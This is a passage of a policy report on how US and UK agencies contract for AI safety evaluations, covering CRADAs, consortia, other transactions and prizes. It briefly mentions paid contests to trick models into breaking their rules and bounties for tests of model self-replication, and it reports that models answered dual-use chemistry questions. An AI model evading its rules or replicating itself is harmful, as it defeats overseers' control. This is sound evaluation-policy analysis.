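The American testing center, which has only $10 million a year, can avoid both a competition and a payment by finding a partner who will do joint research for free. A direct award would avoid only the competition. Federal laboratories arrange such research through a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The center has signed one with the data company Scale AI and another with the nonprofit OpenMined, and NIST uses a standard version to run a consortium of about 280 organizations.

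### What each side may contribute

Congress created these agreements in 1986 so that federal laboratories could develop technology with outside partners and pass on their inventions. The rules are in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The partner may be a company, university, nonprofit or state government, among others. Both sides may contribute staff, services, buildings, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner may contribute money.

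Suppose CAISI and a biosecurity nonprofit want to test whether a program can grade answers about viruses as reliably as an expert. Under a joint research agreement, CAISI could provide two scientists and the use of its computers, and the nonprofit could provide three virologists and 200 questions, but CAISI couldn't pay the virologists.

The legal definition of a CRADA bars the laboratory from paying its partner, and it also excludes procurement contracts and cooperative agreements. A laboratory that wants to pay its partner has to use another instrument and follow the rules for it. Because NIST buys nothing under a CRADA, it doesn't have to hold a competition and can choose a partner without advertising, comparing bids or writing a justification. A disappointed rival could still argue that the agreement was really a purchase, as the protesters did in the housing case, but that is harder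 to show when the government has paid nobody.

When choosing partners, the laboratory's director is required by law to give special consideration to small businesses and to favor firms in the United States that agree to make any resulting products there. If a foreign company or government controls the partner, the director should consider whether that country lets American organizations enter similar agreements.

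The work must also consist of "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. Developing a new test of chemistry knowledge clearly qualifies, but running a finished test on every new model for three years is closer to a routine service, and a CRADA would probably be the wrong kind of agreement for it.

An unusual clause in the law lets a laboratory use its partner's money to hire people for the joint work without counting them towards the agency's limit on staff numbers. This could help a center that is short of staff. In September 2026, when all of CAISSI's teams were closed to applicants, a rich partner could in principle have paid for extra scientists. But the richest potential partners are the developers whose models those scientists would test. The law requires agencies to review their conduct rules for conflicts of interest among present and former employees,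 but it doesn't stop a developer from paying for the people who test its models.

### How NIST approves an agreement

Under a procedure NIST published in 2008, a CRADA begins when a NIST scientist and the partner write a statement of work. The scientist sends it up through the laboratory's managers with a memo asking for approval. If they approve, the documents go to the partnerships office, where the two sides settle the terms. NIST must approve each agreement before the work begins (NIST 2009), a rule it still listed in September 2025.

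The terms deal mostly with inventions and confidentiality. Each side can own what its employees invent. The partner gets the first option to license anything NIST's scientists invent during the project, on reasonable commercial terms. NIST can keep the project's confidential data from the public for up to five years.

If the head of the agency wants a chance to reject or change agreements, the U.S. Code allows 30 days from the date the laboratory presents the agreement, and the agency must explain a rejection in writing. The limit covers only this last review, so the earlier steps can take much longer.

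NOAA, the weather and oceans agency in the same department as NIST, can review a CRADA faster if the agreement uses NOAA's template, because its lawyers have already approved the wording. The partner's lawyers still have to read it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Our CRADA Process* warns that approval may take two to three months longer if the partner is not American-owned. That rule comes from the Energy Department and doesn't bind NIST, but a British evaluation company would be wise to allow for a similar delay.

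A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is quick mainly because it involves no bidding or scoring, but it may still take months if the two sides disagree about who will own the results.

### Scale AI's chemistry benchmark

Scale AI sells data and testing services to companies and governments. In February 2025 it announced a CRADA with the US AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called. On 28 October 2026, 20 months later, Scale published the first benchmark from the agreement, a chemistry test called DualChem.

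The idea grew out of Scale's early contacts with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The center and other government experts then helped decide the test's scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked the questions.

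The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help with legitimate research or with something harmful. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesize a protein, since the same process can make a useful material or a dangerous one. Many older safety tests check whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, but a careful person who intended harm would ask the sort of question a graduate student asks.

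Scale ran the test on more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67% (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). To measure uplift, Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks by themselves and about 48% with a model's help. This gain is large, but the average model scored about as well on its own as these people did with help, so they could have gained a lot by copying the model's answers. That makes the result weak evidence about what they could do in a laboratory.

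More worrying, the models often answered questions they had identified as dual-use. Sehwag told FedScoop that this surprised her most. She had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' seriousness ratings for the questions also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will refuse a question it identifies as dangerous.

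Sehwag's announcement doesn't explain why this took 20 months. The work itself must have taken some of that time, because Scale had to agree on a subject with the government, find chemists, get 600 questions written and reviewed, test the models and run a study with people. The center's reorganization and a long government shutdown, both in 2025, could also have slowed its part, but there is no evidence that either did. The center may have waited less than 20 months, since Scale published a research paper along with the benchmark, and the center could have had the questions months before they were made public.

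The paid route wasn't obviously faster. NIST announced its purchase of chemical and biological evaluations in April 2025 and placed its first known order that October, by which time Scale had had eight months to work.

How the government uses the test is less clear. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions are not public, which makes the test suitable for the center's private use. But NIST's list of AI news had no item about DualChem on 5 December 2026, and neither Scale's announcement nor FedScoop's report describes the center using the test on an unreleased model.

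### OpenMined and tests on private data

The center's agreement with OpenMined covers a method of testing rather than a set of questions. OpenMined is a nonprofit that makes open-source software for computing on data that others own. On 27 March 2026 the center announced that the two would study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

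Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model helps its doctors, and the best evidence is in patients' records. The hospital can't send the records to the government, and the developer doesn't want to hand its model to the hospital. With software such as OpenMined's PySyft, an outside researcher can send a program to where the data is stored. The data's owner checks and runs it, and the researcher gets back only the approved results.

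The same approach could help with a dangerous-chemistry test, because the government wants to hide its questions from the developer and the developer wants to hide its model from the government's contractors. If both sides trusted the software, they might need less time to negotiate access to each new model. That is still a hope, since the agreement is for research into methods. NIST plans to use the results in voluntary standards and advice, including on how to measure how much AI raises workers' productivity. CAISSI has since published a draft guide on evaluating uplift, the kind of document the agreement was meant to inform, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

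A CRADA suits this work better than it suits an urgent test, because nobody needs the method by a particular day and the software is useful to many people besides the center. OpenMined also gets to try its software on a demanding problem with a well-known government laboratory, which is presumably quite valuable to a nonprofit that wants more organizations to adopt its tools.

### The NIST AI consortium

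NIST has also used the CRADA to sign up many partners at once. On 2 November 2023, it invited organizations to join an AI Safety Institute Consortium in a Federal Register notice (2023). Applicants had to send a letter of interest describing what they could contribute, and those NIST accepted signed a standard consortium CRADA. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports that it received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024. In February, about three months after the notice, NIST launched the consortium with more than 200 members.

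NIST reached agreements with 200 organizations quickly because it used a standard text. Negotiating separately with each one would have taken its lawyers years.

The consortium's output is much less impressive, as far as outsiders can tell. Its members held their first meeting in person in December 2024 to review the year's progress and plan research for 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. NIST had promised that the work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that the agency hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members may have given useful advice in private, but without records, outsiders can't confirm that the consortium has finished any evaluations.

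On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium, widened its aims to include innovation and AI adoption, and invited new members. By then it had grown to more than 280 organizations. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but each had to sign an amendment to its CRADA. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August, which suggests little had been happening.

The consortium now has six task groups. They work on:

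- first drafts of standards for testing AI
- labelling data for NIST's program on the risks and impacts of AI
- gaps in the science of evaluation
- flaws in language models that intelligence analysts might use, such as false answers and leaks of sensitive information
- templates for documenting models, data and tests
- chemical and biological security, a group that NIST is restarting

Only the last group focuses on one of the dangers that CAISSI tests for. Its task is to share insights about evaluation, so it may improve the center's tests without building any tests itself.

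NIST estimates that the letter of interest for joining its consortium takes about five minutes to complete, whereas applicants for its research grants had to write a narrative of up to 25 pages. Members are expected to offer expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure or meeting space. NIST accepts suitable organizations in the order they apply, but it will probably review applications only twice a year, so an evaluation group that just misses one review could wait about six months for the next.

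Membership also brings a lot of paperwork. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* requires each organization to name every person who takes part, even briefly or informally, and a new team member has to wait until NIST returns a signed amendment. Because of this delay, and because individuals can't join, the consortium would be a poor way for CAISI to get a particular toxicologist's opinion within days.

Members don't get much publicity either. Under the amended CRADA, they get a fixed statement about their role, which they can't add to and which includes a disclaimer that NIST doesn't endorse their products. They may share NIST's announcements but must clear opinion articles with the agency. Influence is the more likely reason to join. A company that helps write the first draft of a testing standard can argue against requirements that its products would fail, and a nonprofit in the same group can argue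 for them. The 600 letters suggest that many organizations think this influence is worth some unpaid work.

The consortium's size and mix of members would make it a doubtful place to discuss an unreleased model. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, describes a partial solution. NIST may set up separate groups for national-security research, choose their members itself and impose extra security rules. It planned to settle the requirements for classified work later.

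### What a memorandum can promise

A memorandum of understanding records what two organizations intend to do together. It normally commits no money and is not enforceable in court, although the parties can make particular clauses binding, such as one on confidentiality. It also lacks the legal backing of a CRADA, under which NIST can promise a partner a license to its inventions and protect the project's data from disclosure. A memorandum is therefore useful for agreeing on who will do what, but it is a poor basis for work that depends on either side meeting its commitments when doing so becomes difficult.

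The US center used this form in 2024 for its first agreements for access to models, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

On 18 March 2026 the center announced a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies. The GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the center helps the GSA develop ways to measure how well and how securely models perform in everyday government office work. Together they plan to produce guidelines for testing a model before an agency adopts it, and tools for checking it afterwards.

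Here the center supplies the expertise. The GSA gets help from some of the government's few evaluation specialists, and the center gets a chance to see models used in real offices. That may be good for the government as a whole, but working on checklists for office software leaves the center's staff less time for pathogens and cyberattacks. NIST's announcement mentions no payment to compensate the center for that time.

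The public also knows little about the tests. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that a GSA spokesman didn't answer questions about the current methods, the scoring or whether the agency would publish its assessments. Memoranda usually contain no enforceable delivery dates, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether this one has succeeded.

UK AISI could sign a similar memorandum with a nonprofit evaluator without holding a public competition. The two might agree to share methods and warn each other about flaws in their tests. But if the nonprofit promised to deliver a test in return for something valuable, such as computing time, a court might treat the memorandum as a contract, just as it might treat a mislabelled grant as one.

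### Why partners work unpaid, and what it costs them

A partner under a CRADA can contribute a lot of unpaid work. If an expert needs five hours to write and check each question and charges $100 an hour, a set of 600 questions costs $300,000, before anyone has tested a model or recruited volunteers for an uplift study. For comparison, NIST paid SecureBio $331,800 for its order. Scale can afford to donate that much. A nonprofit with a dozen staff can sign a CRADA without the financial history that a European tender requires, but it then has to find a donor to cover the salaries.

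Companies give plausible, public-spirited reasons for taking part. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale wants to help the government "get smarter on AI" and that governments need tests of their own. Microsoft announced partnerships with the US center and UK AISI in May 2026, and wants to combine its experience running AI systems with the governments' expertise. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) presents this as a way to manage risks to national security and public safety and build public trust in advanced AI.

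They have business reasons too. Microsoft sells AI, and people buy more of it if they trust it. Scale sells testing, and the web page with its DualChem announcement ends by inviting readers to hire its experts. Fenkell said the company could "easily" build similar tests in any other field the government cares about. Scale also sells training data, so it may have customers among the developers whose models it tests. Meta, which also develops models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. The government would want to check a partner's work more carefully when the partner has so many interests in the results, though these interests don't mean that the DualChem results are wrong.

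The center also has little power over how fast an unpaid partner works, because it can withhold only its own cooperation, not payment as it could with a late contractor. If a large customer offers Scale's chemists well-paid work in the same month as an access window, the center can only ask them to stay.

A free test can also become expensive later. If Scale keeps control of the questions and the center comes to depend on them, Scale may be the only organization that can update them. The center would then have a good legal case for a sole-source contract, with no competing offer to keep the price down.

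## Other transactions and commercial solutions openings

NIST can skip the purchasing rules in a joint research agreement only because it pays its partner nothing. The Defense Department can pay a partner and still avoid most of those rules by using an "other transaction", an agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. An agency can use one only if a statute authorizes it. The department often picks the partner through a commercial solutions opening, a competition in which it describes a problem and companies propose solutions. Both tools have a reputation for speed, but the official figures only partly support it.

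### What an other transaction leaves out

The Federal Acquisition Regulation doesn't govern other transactions, so the two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper", as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts it, and negotiate the terms. A company doesn't need the special accounting system that the government demands for some large contracts, and it can bargain over the rights to its work instead of accepting standard clauses. The department's spending through other transactions grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the department to prefer them.

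Two defense statutes matter here. Section 4021 of Title 10, the U.S. Code's *Research projects*, covers research. It expects the partners to put in at least as much money as the government where that is practicable, which would rule out many small nonprofits. Section 4022, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, drops that expectation but requires a prototype. The agreement must also meet one of four conditions:

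- A "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- Every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
- Someone other than the federal government pays at least a third of the cost.
- A senior purchasing official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Most AI evaluation groups would meet the first condition just by taking part. A company counts as nontraditional if it has gone at least a year without a defense contract subject to the full cost accounting rules. The test is loose enough that GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional.

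The prototype statute still requires competition "to the maximum extent practicable". If the department chose its partner competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can give that partner the follow-on work without another competition, which ordinary contracts rarely allow.

Some of these freedoms help a small evaluator less than they seem to. The cost accounting rules already exempt small businesses and purchases of commercial services. NIST bought its chemical and biological evaluations through simplified procedures for commercial services, so those suppliers avoided much of the burden without an other transaction. The freedom to change the work as the two sides learn is probably more useful. For example, if a new model gets every question right in the second month, they can agree to build a harder test.

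Losing bidders also have fewer ways to object. The GAO won't normally hear a complaint that an agency misjudged proposals for an other transaction, but it will consider whether the agency could lawfully use one. In 2018 it upheld such a protest by Oracle against a follow-on agreement for cloud computing, because the Army's prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on work and the supplier had not finished the prototype. Congress has since relaxed the rule that the prototype agreement must provide for follow-on work, but the supplier must still complete the prototype. The Court of Federal Claims has also heard some protests about agreements that were meant to lead to a purchase, so other transactions reduce the risk of a lawsuit but don't remove it.

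### From a problem statement to an agreement

The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, developed its commercial solutions opening in 2016. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) sets out the steps and the time that the unit expects them to take:

1. The unit works out the problem with the military office that has it, and checks that companies sell something that might help. This step has no expected length.
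2. It publishes a short statement of the problem for about 10 days. Companies reply with a brief, typically no more than five pages or 15 slides.
3. It invites the authors of the best briefs to pitch their ideas.
4. It asks the successful companies for full proposals, negotiates the price and terms, and signs. The third and fourth steps together should take 60 to 90 days.
5. The company builds and demonstrates the prototype over 12 to 24 months, after which the department may buy more.

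Suppose an agency wants to know whether an AI agent could shut down a water plant. In an ordinary purchase, it might have to specify the simulated plant, the number of attacks and the scoring before speaking to any bidder in detail. In a commercial solutions opening, it can ask companies to propose a credible way to find out. One company might offer a physical copy of a plant's control system and another a cheaper software simulation, and the agency could pay for both. In a project on military communications in space, the unit received 132 proposals and could fund only eight at first, but it added more awards later as new needs appeared.

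This seems a good way to buy evaluations, because the buyer often knows which risks worry it but not how to measure them. Losing bidders also waste less effort, since a nonprofit can write five pages in a few days, much less work than a NIST grant application. The process attracts many applicants. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that in fiscal year 2022 the unit received 1,636 proposals for 36 solicitations and made 81 prototype awards worth about $204.8 million. That is an average of 45 proposals to read for each solicitation and about $2.5 million for each award.

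The process brings in new companies. Douglas Beck, then the unit's director, told a House committee that the unit had made 531 prototype awards to 411 suppliers. Over 91% of the suppliers were nontraditional, and 32% were working with the department for the first time, as an AI evaluation group that has never held a government contract would be.

### How long it has really taken

The unit has mostly missed its own target. GAO found that 85% of agreements made in fiscal years 2016 to 2023 took longer than 90 days from the arrival of a company's proposal to the award, "averaging about 172 days". The unit's officials looked into the causes in 2023 and kept the target as an ideal they did not expect to reach soon. For fiscal year 2022, ExecutiveGov gives an average of 142 business days, or more than six months, though that count may start from a different point.

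| Purchase | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit, target | Company's proposal arrives | Award | 60 to 90 days |
| Defense Innovation Unit, fiscal years 2016 to 2023 | Company's proposal arrives | Award | About 172 days on average |
| NIST, chemical and biological agreements | Request for quotations, 22 April 2025 | Award, 14 August 2025 | 114 days |
| DSIT, chemical and biological tender | Notice, 13 August 2024 | Award, 10 February 2025 | 181 days |

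Including the 10 days for replies, the unit took about six months from notice to award, almost exactly as long as DSIT's open tender. NIST's ordinary purchase was much quicker than either. The comparison is a little unfair to the unit, because NIST signed agreements that promised no money and contained mostly standard clauses, while the unit was negotiating terms for prototypes that cost millions. But the time spent negotiating is a drawback of writing agreements from scratch.

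Supporters can point to better results elsewhere. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advised the president on AI, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. NAIAC's *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024) reports that Tradewind, a purchasing program run by the Pentagon's AI office, typically awarded prototype agreements within 30 to 60 days, but doesn't specify when that period starts. The Space Force told the GAO that using an other transaction had cut two to three months from a selection it had expected to take five. The Space Force had replaced much of the usual paperwork with oral presentations.

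A testing body would still have to sign the agreement before a model arrived, but setting one up as quickly as through Tradewind would be much less of a burden. The Tradewind figures also show that the process doesn't have to take six months, as it does at the Defense Innovation Unit.

### What the Pentagon has bought

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has bought AI testing from Scale AI, the company that later published the DualChem benchmark. In February 2024 DefenseScoop (2024) reported a one-year contract to build a system for testing large language models. Scale AI said it would write benchmarks for military uses and run them on its own platform. One such use was organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write to record what went right and wrong in an operation.

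The Pentagon wanted this evaluation to show whether a model would do a military job well, whereas CAISSI mainly evaluates whether a model would help someone do harm. The office probably used an other transaction, since *From Prototype to Production* (Harris 2025), by Scale's head of defense, describes the company's previous two and a half years with the office as a series of prototype agreements.

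Those prototypes led to a much larger deal. On 17 September 2025 Scale announced a five-year production agreement, also an other transaction, worth up to $100 million. The first project under it, worth $40.7 million, paid Scale to prepare the department's data for use in AI and involved no testing, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). On 6 May 2026, 231 days after the first announcement, Scale announced that the office had raised the ceiling to $500 million. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) reported that demand had outgrown the original limit.

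A testing center would want an order process like this one. Any part of the Defense Department can start a project without a new competition by sending money to the central contracting office, which has already agreed on prices with Scale. The AI office also pays part of the cost. Harris (2026) writes in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that this lets teams "move at mission speed", but doesn't say how many days it takes. The agreement covers data labeling, software for building and testing models, and a tool that helps officers make decisions, so it isn't clear how much of the $500 million will pay for tests.

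Like NIST's standing agreements, though, this agreement shuts out newer companies, however large its ceiling becomes. Under the prototype statute, as Congress amended it in December 2024, if follow-on work is expected to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress. The first ceiling was exactly $100 million, so it did not trigger these requirements.

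The Pentagon also holds the competition early through its Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, where companies submit pitch videos for government staff to assess. According to Scale AI's *Contracts*, the approved videos count as already competed, so an agency can hire one of these companies much as it would a sole source, without further justification. Scale won an earlier other transaction for data labeling this way, according to Tradewinds' *Scale AI awarded a new OTA, by the Department of Defense*. By contrast, DSIT must invite new bids for each job from the suppliers on its AI list. However, a video can show that a company has a test but not that the test measures the right thing, so for dangerous biology an expert would still have to read the questions.

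On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit published a solicitation called MYSTIC DEPOT for an "evaluation harness", the software that feeds tests to a model and records the results. The unit used a commercial solutions opening, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. It wants to test new models against military benchmarks "as they are released", according to its notice, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The harness should accept any company's AI through a standard connection and measure whether people working with AI do better than people or AI alone. The government would define the benchmarks itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies is taking part.

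Buying a harness slowly makes sense because the harness is useful for every later model. If a company replied within 10 days and the unit then took its average of 172 days, the award would have come in early September 2026. On the unit's usual schedule, the work would then take a year or more.

The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, can use other transactions, but it also has a blanket purchase agreement for evaluations, much like NIST's. Under this ordinary purchasing arrangement, vetted suppliers take orders for work such as test design, data sets and trials with users. CDAO also offers its own experts to help other parts of the department write their requirements.

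### Does a test suite count as a prototype?

The prototype statute defines a prototype project broadly. It can be a proof of concept, a model, a process, a new defense use for a commercial technology, or a demonstration that something is useful in operations. The first version of an evaluation harness easily qualifies. So does a new method for testing whether an AI agent can sabotage a computer network, if the agency wants to find out whether the method works.

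A set of 300 chemistry questions is harder to classify. If nobody has shown that scores on such questions can predict success in a laboratory, writing the questions and checking the predictions is a proof of concept. If the agency already trusts the method and only wants more questions, it is buying a product. Running a finished test on each new model is a service, and calling every new model a new prototype would be hard to justify.

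The follow-on rule solves much of this problem. The statute lets the department pay a successful partner to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the results for continued use. An agency could pay for the first version of a test as a prototype, then pay the same group to update it and run it on later models. The agency would need to plan for this from the start, and the prototype would have to succeed.

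The second requirement may be harder for AI safety work to meet. The project must be directly relevant to making Defense Department staff more effective, or to improving systems that the department uses or plans to acquire. A test of whether a model can summarize intelligence reports would clearly qualify. A test of whether a public chatbot could help a terrorist make a nerve agent might also qualify, since the department has to protect its troops from chemical weapons, but the connection is less direct. A study of whether chatbots manipulate voters almost certainly wouldn't qualify.

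### Can NIST use these tools?

Outside the Defense Department, the authority to use other transactions depends on the agency and often on the program. NAIAC counts eleven agencies that Congress had authorized to use them by 2016, including NASA and the departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Transportation. The Coast Guard has its own authority for research, under the U.S. Code section *Research projects; transactions other than contracts and grants*.

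CAISI appears to have no authority to use other transactions for its evaluations. In the semiconductor law of 2022, Congress let the Commerce Secretary use them to carry out that program, and NIST runs its research side. But testing whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen has nothing to do with making chips. NIST's general statute mentions contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and joint research, but not other transactions. NIST did plan to use one for a manufacturing institute, but permission for one program doesn't carry over to another.

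The rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation can't fix this, because a regulation can't give an agency a power that Congress has withheld. Congress could grant the authority with one sentence of legislation. In 2024, NAIAC proposed giving it to at least three civilian agencies, on condition that each has a procurement innovation lab to train staff and record what works. NAIAC suggested starting with agencies that already have a lab. The Commerce Department has one, so it would be a natural candidate.

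Congress could also move the testing to an agency that already has other transaction authority. The Energy Department has it, and in September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create an AI evaluation program there. That would solve the legal problem, but contracting authority would be an odd reason to choose which agency tests AI.

In the meantime, the center may be able to use a commercial solutions opening through the General Services Administration, its partner in the March 2026 memorandum. The agency has pilot authority to run these competitions for innovative commercial products and services, up to $25 million per contract. They lead to ordinary fixed-price contracts rather than other transactions, so the center would get the short briefs and pitches but not the freedom to write an agreement from scratch. The authority expires on 30 September 2027.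 At the Defense Innovation Unit's average pace, the agency would have to publish a problem statement by about the end of March 2027 to sign a contract before then.

A defense agency could also run a purchase with CAISSI's participation, as the intelligence agencies are doing with the evaluation harness. The project would still have to serve a defense purpose, and CAISSI would have to wait behind the military's own priorities.

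### Would the authority make the center faster?

Flexibility is a stronger reason than speed to give CAISI this authority. NAIAC argues that buyers of AI need to revise their criteria after seeing how a system performs, and that the standard rules make this very hard. Buyers of evaluation work have the same need, since a test that is difficult in January may be trivial by June. A specialist group that would refuse a standard contract might also accept one with negotiated terms.

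Much of the delay seems to come from habit. NAIAC reports that contracting staff often avoid faster methods that the ordinary rules already allow, because they fear protests and blame. In one example it gives, the Food and Drug Administration bought a software system in 94 days with help from Homeland Security's innovation lab, while a typical purchase takes more than 180. Before waiting for Congress, it would be worth NIST trying part of the commercial solutions opening by asking for five-page briefs and oral pitches in its simplified purchases.

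Critics of other transactions also have evidence. The GAO found that the Pentagon can't tell how often its prototypes lead to production. Of the 48 standard production contracts that the department said had grown out of prototypes, only seven had. About 94% of the money went to agreements with a significant nontraditional participant, but the department doesn't know how much of it those participants received. Four large traditional contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, together received $8.2 billion over four years. So the evidence that other transactions bring in new companies is strong for the Defense Innovation Unit but much weaker for the department as a whole.

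Cost is another worry. Ten of the 18 weapons programs that the GAO examined planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly because those contracts let officials see a supplier's costs and avoid overpaying. CAISI has a small budget and could absorb few expensive mistakes. It would also depend on agreements officers, the specially trained staff who decide which protections to write into each agreement. The Defense Innovation Unit has made hundreds of these agreements and still takes almost six months on average to make one. NIST's officers would probably be slower at first.

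Follow-on orders would be the main benefit, but they come late. If CAISSI had the authority and published a problem statement on 4 January 2027, it would sign an agreement in early July 2027 at the unit's average pace. If the prototype then took 12 months, the shortest time the unit plans for, the first follow-on order without competition could come in July 2028. The center could get some use out of the partner sooner by including trials on new models in the prototype agreement, since a prototype test is not really finished until it has been run on an unreleased model.

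## Prizes, bounties and public red-teaming competitions

CAISI would need a new law to use other transactions for its evaluations, but it can already offer prizes. In a prize competition, an agency announces a problem and a reward, lets anyone eligible try, and pays only those who succeed. A bounty is similar but usually pays for every acceptable result instead of ranking entrants.

### Paying for results

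Suppose an institute wants a test of whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer. It could hire a company for 100 hours at £150 an hour, and it would owe £15,000 even if the test was useless. If it offers a £15,000 bounty instead, it pays nothing for a useless test, and whoever wrote it has worked 100 hours for free. Someone with an even chance of success would average only £75 an hour. Many good people will refuse those odds, so the institute has to offer more money or accept fewer entrants.

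In return, the institute doesn't have to know in advance who is good at the job. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs a public website called the Arena, where people compete for money by tricking models into breaking their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. That lawyer would have had little chance of winning a government contract. In March 2025, when NIST looked for groups to test models' skill at AI research, it wanted people who had already assessed advanced models.

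The judges of a prize can examine completed work, while a panel that scores bids for a contract has to guess from a proposal whether the bidder will do good work. Finished work is much better evidence, but reading 200 finished tests takes longer than reading 200 short proposals.

American agencies had held nearly 1,000 prize competitions since 2010, with a median purse of $80,000 in fiscal year 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020). The report found little information on whether prizes work, and describes them as an addition to grants and contracts rather than a replacement.

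### The American prize statute

Section 3719 of Title 15, the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, lets the head of any federal agency offer prizes for innovation that could advance the agency's mission. The main conditions are:

- The agency must publish the subject, the entry rules, the size of the prize and the basis for choosing winners.
- Only US citizens and permanent residents can win cash, along with organizations that have both their incorporation and their main place of business in the United States.
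- Entrants must accept the risks of taking part and carry liability insurance or show that they can pay claims, though the agency may waive the insurance rule.
- Judges may come from outside the government but can't have financial or family ties to an entrant.
- The government gets no rights in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent, though it may negotiate a license.
- The agency can't announce a prize until it has all the money, either from Congress or through a written promise from a donor.

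The head of the agency must approve awards of more than $1 million, and the agency must give Congress 30 days' notice before offering prize money above $50 million. A competition for AI tests would probably stay well below both limits. The statute sets no minimum entry period, so once CAISI had written the rules and found the judges and the money, it could open a competition on the day it published the notice.

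The nationality rule is a serious drawback for AI evaluation, because neither the Melbourne lawyer nor a British evaluation company could win a cash prize under this statute. The rule on intellectual property also needs care, because a winner who keeps the rights to a test could publish it and ruin it for later use.

The funding rule is more helpful to a center with such a small budget. An agency may ask companies and nonprofits to fund the prize money, as long as it gives donors no special consideration. Developers already sponsor such competitions. But if a developer paid for a prize that CAISI judged, people would reasonably ask whether the donor's models got an easier test.

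### UK AISI's fund and its bounty

In autumn 2024, UK AISI wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", according to DSIT. It set up a fund to buy tests from outsiders and hired Smarter Society to administer it for £2.3 million, though DSIT had allowed for up to £5.3 million. The contract ran for 161 days, from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025.

DSIT describes the contract as one for administering the fund and does not say how much of the £2.3 million was for the people who wrote the tests. The sum seems too large for five months of administration alone, so it probably included payments to the test writers.

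UK AISI ran a bounty for outside evaluations within those 161 days. It asked for tests of autonomous systems, including tests of whether a model could replicate itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license agent scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. DSIT doesn't mention the bounty in the contract notice, but the fund very likely paid for it, because the aim and dates match so closely.

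The bounty had two stages, which spared people from building a whole test that UK AISI didn't want:

1. Applicants sent a design. The deadline was 30 November 2024, but UK AISI extended it to 14 December because of "higher-than-expected interest". A member of its technical staff was to review each design, with feedback due by 19 January 2025.
2. Successful applicants received £2,000 for computing costs and built the test, with more feedback along the way. UK AISI hoped for most of the work by 15 February and would accept nothing after 15 March.

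UK AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task, or £3,000 to £15,000 in total, and more for exceptional work. At those rates, a task would take between 15 and 150 hours to develop. Applicants still risked their test failing, but the feedback and the £2,000 made that risk smaller than in an ordinary prize.

UK AISI hasn't published how many designs it received, how many tests it accepted or how much it paid. That is a shame, because this was the most direct attempt by any of the institutes to buy tests from a crowd. If the whole £2.3 million had gone to successful authors, it would have bought about 135 tests at the top of the usual payment range or 460 at the bottom, including £2,000 per test for computing. The true number must be lower, because Smarter Society had to be paid and some people will have received computing money for tests that failed.

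The schedule was also tight at the end. If someone submitted a test on 15 March, UK AISI had 16 days to check it and arrange payment before Smarter Society's contract ended.

### The Gray Swan competitions

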